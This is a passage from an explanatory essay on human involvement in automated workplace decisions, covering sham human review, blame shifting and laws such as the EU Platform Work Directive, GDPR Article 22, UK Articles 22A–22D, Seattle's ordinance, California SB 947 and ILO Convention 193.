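They call it "skeuomorphic humanity" when a person seems to be involved but has no influence, and give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who sympathizes but can't make exceptions. In design, a skeuomorphic feature imitates an older technology without doing its job, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The clerk's presence suggests that a good argument might work, so people waste effort making one. Stephen Normandin was in that position for 26 days if the names at the bottom of his emails from Amazon belonged to people who couldn't reopen his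 account.

In "faux automation", people make the decision but the process looks automatic. Sebastian Galassi's family saw an automatic message from Glovo, although a manager had proposed closing his account and an employee had done it by hand. In such cases, people get angry with the software and overlook those who made the decision.

Presenting a person as the decision-maker can also hide who is at fault. Susienka borrows, through Karen Yeung, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone". The phrase describes a person who takes the blame and so protects the system, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* applies the idea to workers who are held responsible when software fails and may have no right to reject its recommendations.

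Marta's supervisor could easily end up in that position. The warehouse gives him ten seconds per warning and a target to meet. If a court found that a warning was false, the company could point to his name on it and discipline him for carelessness. Marta would blame the wrong person, and the company would have used them both. The recruiter who felt in control because she was responsible might be in the same position without realizing it.

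A human may still have value in the process without changing the decision. The Social Science Research Council reports that one researcher has called the human in the loop "procedural theater", but people value some procedures that are only for show. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that dignity can be a reason for a person to deliver momentous news, such as a terminal diagnosis, even if that person had no part in reaching the conclusion. They also note that American judges must step aside if they appear partial, whether or not they are. The comparison with judges is limited, though, because that rule protects confidence in a hearing that really takes place.

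It matters whether a supervisor who delivers the software's decision is honest about his role. Suppose he tells Marta, "The system issued this and I can't cancel it. I'm sorry. Here is who can." He has shown her some courtesy and told her the truth about her situation. He may even learn about the queue from her reply and report it. Now suppose he says he reviewed her record and decided on a warning himself, when he did neither. She will probably feel better treated than if he had told her the truth, since people like to think that somebody has considered them.

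A company that measured only her satisfaction would record the sham review as an improvement, but she is worse off. She thinks a person has already weighed her side of the story, so she may not bother to appeal, or she may spend her effort pleading with a man who has no power. The company has influenced her choices by giving her a belief it knows is false. Anyone who thinks that respecting people means letting them reason about their actual circumstances should count this as a second wrong, in addition to the warning, even if she never finds out.

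### Involvement before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right to a human decision "has failed on all counts", including the protection of dignity. He gave some of his reasoning in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), where he argues that research on people and machines doesn't support an outright ban on automated decisions, even as a way to achieve the EU legislators' own aims, and that human intervention is sometimes counterproductive.

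He cites the "MABA-MABA trap", a phrase from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The name refers to old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and the trap is to assume that pairing a person with a machine will combine the strengths on both lists. That assumption can fail, as it did with the German and Italian professionals, though it sometimes holds, as it did with the Danish recruiters.

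He also objects to a single rule for lending, health care and employment, because he expects it to be too vague, too detailed or both. He would have people help shape the system beforehand, challenge its decisions afterwards and regularly review its overall effects, instead of protecting a human decision at one moment.

A reviewer could have found the racial bias in the American experiment by looking at the totals, but not by judging a single pair of résumés. The recruiters who relied on scoring guides written by AI needed a say in those guides before they came into use.

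The scheme also has gaps. Warehouse workers can elect someone to speak for them before the company installs a points system, but future job applicants can't, because nobody yet knows who they are. And a challenge to a decision usually ends with a human reviewer, who faces the same pressures as a human who decides at the start. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says of a human in the loop that "often it won't work". He needs a reason to expect more from the person who hears the challenge, and one possible reason is that this person has the worker's account to consider.

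Adams-Prassl would allow targeted bans on automating particular decisions, and gives ending a contract of employment as an example. So he objects more to a general right to a human decision than to requiring one for dismissal.

His verdict on dignity is harder to accept. If companies evaded the right by having people press "approve", the right failed in practice, but that doesn't show that a real human decision would fail to respect anyone. Susienka could accept all these experiments, since she never claimed that people decide more accurately than software. But the American results should worry her. Those participants presumably thought they were judging the applicants for themselves, yet their choices followed the advice almost exactly. If a supervisor sincerely takes responsibility for a judgment that came mostly from the software, it isn't obvious that he has considered Marta.

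### What a review needs in order to restore respect

One remedy would be for the reviewer to read Marta's explanation, look at the gate records and write down what he thinks before seeing the points and the proposed warning. This is an inference from the experiments, which didn't test it. It would take longer and is practical only where there are few enough cases.

He also has to be free to disagree with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, among its conditions for real oversight, that overriding the software does not harm the career of a reviewer whose employer measures throughput, and that training includes cases where the software is known to be wrong. A simple way to apply this in the warehouse would be to require two sentences of reasons whether he approves a warning or refuses it, because approval will always be easier if only refusals need reasons.

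A reviewer can respect a worker without changing the software's recommendation. If Marta was late six times, a supervisor who hears her out and confirms the warning has treated her properly, as long as he could have decided otherwise. So a low rate of disagreement between reviewers and software doesn't show whether workers are treated with dignity.

The company should also tell her what the software did and what the supervisor did. An honest account of a shared decision might be, "The software counted six late arrivals and proposed a warning, and I checked them and agreed." If nobody checked, the company should say so and tell her how to get someone to look. The company, and not just the supervisor, should answer for mistakes that he had no time or information to catch. Otherwise, the review will protect the company by shifting blame to him.

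Finally, someone has to check the reviewers' decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs while others look for patterns over days or weeks. They are mostly concerned with software faults, but the records used to find those patterns would also show whether a supervisor cancels warnings for his friends and confirms them for everyone else. Each decision could look considerate on its own, and Marta would have no way of knowing that other workers had given the same excuse and got a different answer.

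## Which laws now require a human decision-maker?

The EU has made some of these conditions legal duties, but only for companies that organize work through an app or website. Its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human being to make any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates a platform worker's account or contract, or that does the worker equivalent harm.

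Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the worker explicitly consents. The directive has neither exception, so it excludes software from one kind of decision whatever the worker prefers. It also protects self-employed workers, so a platform can't avoid the rule by calling its couriers independent contractors.

The preamble defines a restriction broadly, as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including on access to assignments. Closing a driver's account for an afternoon therefore requires a human decision, and quietly cutting a courier off from the best routes probably does too. The Dutch authority fined Uber for temporary account closures, which Uber defended partly on the grounds that they were brief. That would be no defense under the directive.

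The directive is vaguer about what the person has to do. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their software, gives those people the authority to override it, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That would help a reviewer whose boss holds every refusal against him, but the protections cover staff who oversee and evaluate the system. The rule that a human being must decide on account closures doesn't mention that person's training, time or independence, so an employee who approves thirty closures in five minutes arguably complies with it. Courts will probably rule this out by applying the GDPR's test of meaningful human intervention, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber's team in Krakow, though they don't have to use that test.

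### How a worker can challenge a closure

The directive also says what the worker can do next. Take a courier whose account a platform closes after its software flagged her:

1. By her first working day, the platform must have told her the grounds on which it closes accounts.
2. By the day the closure takes effect, it must give her written reasons.
3. She can discuss the facts and the reasons with a contact person who has the training and authority for the job.
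4. She can ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks.
5. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it within two weeks or, if it can't, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or giving it up.

Under these rules, Amazon would have had to give Stephen Normandin its reasons on the day he lost his account, and a person he could tell about the locked gates. It would have had to answer his appeal within 14 days, rather than the 26 it took. He would still have earned nothing from Flex while he waited, because the directive doesn't require companies to keep an account open during a review.

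The deadlines are not quite consistent. The platform has two weeks from the original decision to reverse it, but two weeks from the worker's request to answer her. If she asks on day ten, the answer can arrive on day 24, ten days after the deadline for reversing the decision.

A bigger limit is that the platform has to reverse a decision only if it infringes the worker's rights. A self-employed courier often has no right to a good reason for losing her account, so a harsh decision may not infringe any of her rights. She could still object to a decision based on false data, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. That might have been Normandin's best argument.

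The review procedure also excludes "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation that protects businesses selling through online platforms. Some self-employed drivers may fall into this group. The 2019 regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints, but the EU is considering repealing parts of it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Depending on which parts are repealed, these drivers could lose one review procedure without gaining the other. The exclusion doesn't affect the main rule, so a person must still decide whether to close these drivers' accounts.

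Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine platforms up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as under the GDPR.

### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and that France's labor minister had admitted France would be late.

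The delay matters because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin whose account was closed by software can't yet sue the platform under the directive, so she has to rely on Article 22 and argue about whether a person played a meaningful part in the decision. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistleblower directive late. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are delaying in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked it to.

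National laws may also require less than the directive does. An adviser at Estonia's economy ministry told dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) that under the Estonian bill a person must take part in decisions to dismiss workers, block accounts or limit payments. That is weaker than requiring a person to make the decision, and if the final law keeps this wording, a platform could argue that a glance at the software's proposal is enough. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports a different concern about the Czech Republic, where Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the government will use the directive as a Trojan horse to cut protections elsewhere in labor law.

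### The UK permits automation, with safeguards

The UK has moved in the other direction. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Before then, a company could fully automate a significant decision only under one of Article 22's three exceptions. Now it can do so on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records or union membership.

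In return, the company must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. So the UK has moved from generally restricting these decisions to giving people a right to have them reviewed.

In the UK, Marta's warehouse could justify automating her warning by its interest in staff arriving on time, but in the EU it would need an exception to automate it.

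The change affects hiring more. Suppose software rejects 460 of 500 applicants for a job in Leeds. If one in ten of them asks for a person to review the decision, a recruiter has 46 applications to read, which takes a little over two hours, compared with 25 hours for all 500. This saving is the best argument for the reform. The argument against it is that hardly anyone will ask, because rejected applicants don't know whether the software made a mistake and gain little by finding out.

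The new articles also set a statutory test for rubber-stamping. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and in judging this, companies must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. They could require that reviewers have time and information, or accept much less.

The older dismissal law that Philippa Collins describes still applies, so an employer that lets software dismiss an employee may comply with the new articles and still lose in an employment tribunal. Workers without employee status can rely only on the new articles.

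### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the EU some way in the same direction, as part of a package of changes to its digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 kept the three cases in which a company may automate a significant decision, but added that the exception for contracts would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

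That addition would have removed the main obstacle for employers, because the fact that a recruiter could read the applications in a few days would no longer have counted against them. Rejected applicants would still have had the right to ask for a person to be involved afterwards.

Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the proposal to allow more automated decisions. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a first draft dated February 20, removed it, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, also found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped, and welcomed this.

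The Council adopted its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Summaries of that position by the Society for Computers & Law and in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* cover personal data, research, cookies and security breaches, but neither mentions automated decisions. The Council seems to have left Article 22 unchanged, though the summaries may omit something. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Most members of its largest group, the center-right European People's Party, have tended to favor looser digital rules, while the center-left has wanted to keep the current ones. The Commission's version could therefore return in the negotiations, and Article 22 will stay as it is until they end.

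### Seattle, Colorado and California

American rules on human decision-makers come from cities and states. Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on January 1, 2025. It requires platforms to have a reasonable deactivation policy, give workers 14 days' notice and the records behind the decision, and have a person review every deactivation. Workers can also challenge the decision. The notice period doesn't apply to egregious misconduct, so a platform can immediately deactivate a driver it accuses of assault.

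The ordinance would have helped Normandin more than the EU's directive would have. He could have kept working during the notice period while he explained about the gates, and a reviewer would have had a standard to apply, because the ordinance requires the policy to be reasonable.

A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hailing companies to publish a policy on suspending and deactivating drivers, explain each decision in writing, and have a process for drivers to request reconsideration. Colorado has a similar act for delivery drivers, which Amazon describes to its Flex drivers there. Both laws mostly give drivers a right to reasons and an appeal, so they help drivers who are willing and able to argue after their accounts have been closed.

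In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required human involvement in discipline and dismissal. The bill also covered hiring, pay, schedules and task allocation, and would generally have required employers to give 30 days' notice before using software for such decisions, according to Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13.

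Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that the governor vetoed the bill because he thought that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools", and that its limits on using customer ratings might stop companies from rewarding good workers. He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming state privacy rules worked. From January 1, 2027, those rules will generally require larger businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as hiring and dismissal, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

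A narrower successor, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026 and takes effect on July 1, 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that it drops hiring, promotion and task allocation, and covers employees but not independent contractors. The act therefore doesn't cover most drivers and couriers.

The act, as described in National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the person finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact. Employees can also ask for a description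 of the data about them that the software used.

The act doesn't define "primarily", and lawyers expect to argue about its meaning in court. The word still closes a gap in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A supervisor who follows the software's proposals all morning is relying on it primarily, if not solely, so pressing "approve" isn't enough to avoid the rule.

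The corroboration may be weak, because the reviewer can use the same data that the software used instead of other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If Marta's supervisor compares her six points with the badge reader's log, he will find six late arrivals and confirm the warning. Only the gate records or a conversation with her would show that the log was misleading, and the act lets him skip both. It is also unclear whether her warehouse's points system is covered, since the act applies to software that produces scores from data analytics but excludes calculators and databases.

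Employment in California remains at will, so the warehouse could still dismiss Marta for no reason, as long as it didn't rely on software to do it. The act's protection against bad software doesn't extend to bad supervisors. But the act does give a reviewer something definite to check, namely whether the software's output is accurate and complete.

### The ILO's convention

The ILO adopted its first standard on platform work, Convention No. 193, on June 12, 2026. Delegates of governments, employers and workers passed it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).

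Article 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) lets workers ask for a written explanation of significant software-generated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. If the software withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their work, they can also ask for a review "as appropriate". Governments must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in providing these explanations and reviews.

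The ILO convention is much weaker than the EU's rule. It lets software decide, and a worker gets a review only on request. The text doesn't plainly require a person to conduct the review. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that it must be read to require one, because software that reconsiders its own decision using the same data and logic hasn't really reviewed anything. He is a labor law professor and discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

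His argument works against a program that just repeats the same calculation, but it is weaker against a separate system that reads the worker's explanation and checks new facts, as a current language model could. The words "human involvement" support him more firmly, but a government could say that a manager who supervises the reviewing software is appropriately involved. The record of the negotiations won't settle the question because, De Stefano reports, the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed on this article in private.

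The convention also requires governments to prohibit closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. De Stefano reads "unlawful" as including groundless or arbitrary closures, which breach the general legal duty of good faith. If courts agree, reviewers would have a standard to apply even when the worker is self-employed. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification.

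### The rules side by side

The table lists the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | When a person is involved | Reasons owed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive (national laws due December 2, 2026) | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Before any closure or restriction, and in reviews | In writing, by the day it takes effect | Reversal or compensation if the decision infringed the worker's rights |
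| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Anyone, including job applicants | Before, unless an exception applies. Then afterwards, on request | Information about the logic involved | Right to contest, compensation, fines |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D (in force) | Anyone, including job applicants | Afterwards, on request | Information about the decision | Right to contest, compensation, fines |
| Seattle ordinance (in force) | App-based workers | Review of every deactivation | Notice and records, usually 14 days ahead | Internal challenge, then the city or the courts |
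| Colorado ride-hailing law (in force) | Ride-hailing drivers | Afterwards, if the driver asks the company to reconsider | In writing | Reconsideration by the company |
| California SB 947 (from July 1, 2027) | Employees, for discipline and dismissal | Before, if the employer relies primarily on software | Notice that software was used, and the employee's data on request | Employer can't use an uncorroborated result, state and local officials enforce |
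| ILO Convention No. 193 (not yet binding) | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Afterwards, on request, "as appropriate" | In writing, on request | Review, and remedies under national law |

Job applicants get the least protection. Only the two general data protection rules cover them fully, and California removed hiring from its bill before the bill passed. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell applicants about the software used in recruitment, but it doesn't require a person to make the hiring decision.

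The directive doesn't cover ordinary employees in the EU such as Marta, who works in a warehouse, so a courier who delivers the parcels she packs may have a stronger right to a human decision than she does. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that workers need an explanation and a review because software influences decisions about their livelihoods, wherever they work. It therefore suggests the ILO's convention as a benchmark for other workplaces, but accepts that existing ways to appeal may justify different rules. That qualification is fair, since a German employee may have a works council and a French employee may have an interview before any dismissal, although many employees have neither.

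### The reasons lawmakers give

None of the new European and international texts gives dignity as its reason for requiring a person. The ILO's convention and the UK's new articles don't use the word. The directive's preamble uses it once, in citing the EU Charter right to working conditions that respect workers' health, safety and dignity. The European Union says a human being should decide on closing accounts because of the "serious impact" of these decisions on the people they affect.

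The preamble's reason for reserving the decision to a person, that so much is at stake, resembles Susienka's view that grave decisions need someone to bear their weight. If lawmakers had cared only about mistakes, they could have required platforms to test their software and correct errors, which the directive also does to some extent. But the preamble's wording is also consistent with a simpler belief that people catch errors and that errors matter more when they deprive someone of a living.

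Politicians have been blunter. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that an algorithm must never take away a person's livelihood. Jerry McNerney, the senator behind California's act, pointed to software's errors, bias and misjudgments, and added that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. His last remark comes close to the argument that letting software judge people places machines above them.

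### Cost, speed and fraud

Employers' public objections have mostly been about cost and paperwork. The delivery company Wolt welcomed Estonia's decision to add nothing to the directive, and said extra requirements would have been an unjustified administrative burden. Newsom made a similar point about notices in his veto. These objections are more convincing against requiring employers to tell every employee about every scheduling tool than against requiring a person to review dismissals.

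The cost of having a person decide each account closure depends more on a platform's operating hours than on the number of closures. Foodinho blocked couriers' accounts about 150 times a day in 2022. At three minutes each, that is seven and a half hours of work a day. But couriers also work at night and on Sundays, and keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees. That is a small expense for a company with more than 30,000 couriers. A platform with twenty couriers would have few closures, and its manager could probably handle them by phone.

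A reviewer can see in three minutes that a document has expired, but needs longer to judge whether a courier committed fraud, so the main cost of review is in disputed cases.

The objection about speed is stronger, because the directive has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has threatened her, a platform in the EU will need someone awake to suspend the account. Software could not suspend it for an hour until a person takes over, because the directive covers every suspension, however short. Seattle's notice rule seems better designed, because its exception for egregious misconduct lets platforms act fast when speed matters.

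Fraud raises the same problem. According to the directive's preamble, some people rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors, and platforms should verify identities reliably. Platforms do this partly by asking workers for selfies. If the face doesn't match, software can lock the account in a second, but the directive requires a person to look at the two photographs first. That takes perhaps a minute and protects workers whose pictures were just badly lit.

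Platforms may also worry that written reasons will help cheats avoid detection. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their software and how much each one counts. A driver who learns that long detours trigger a fraud alert can take slightly shorter ones. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal told Uber that a company may withhold some details but not everything, and that approach would probably work here too.

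Large-scale fraud is harder to reconcile with the rule. If criminals open 5,000 fake accounts in an evening, nobody can examine each one in time to prevent damage. A manager could look at the pattern and close all 5,000 at once, and the directive doesn't clearly forbid this, because a human would have made the decision. But if forty of the closed accounts belonged to real couriers who fit the pattern, nobody would have considered their cases individually. They would have to ask for a review and could wait two weeks for an answer.
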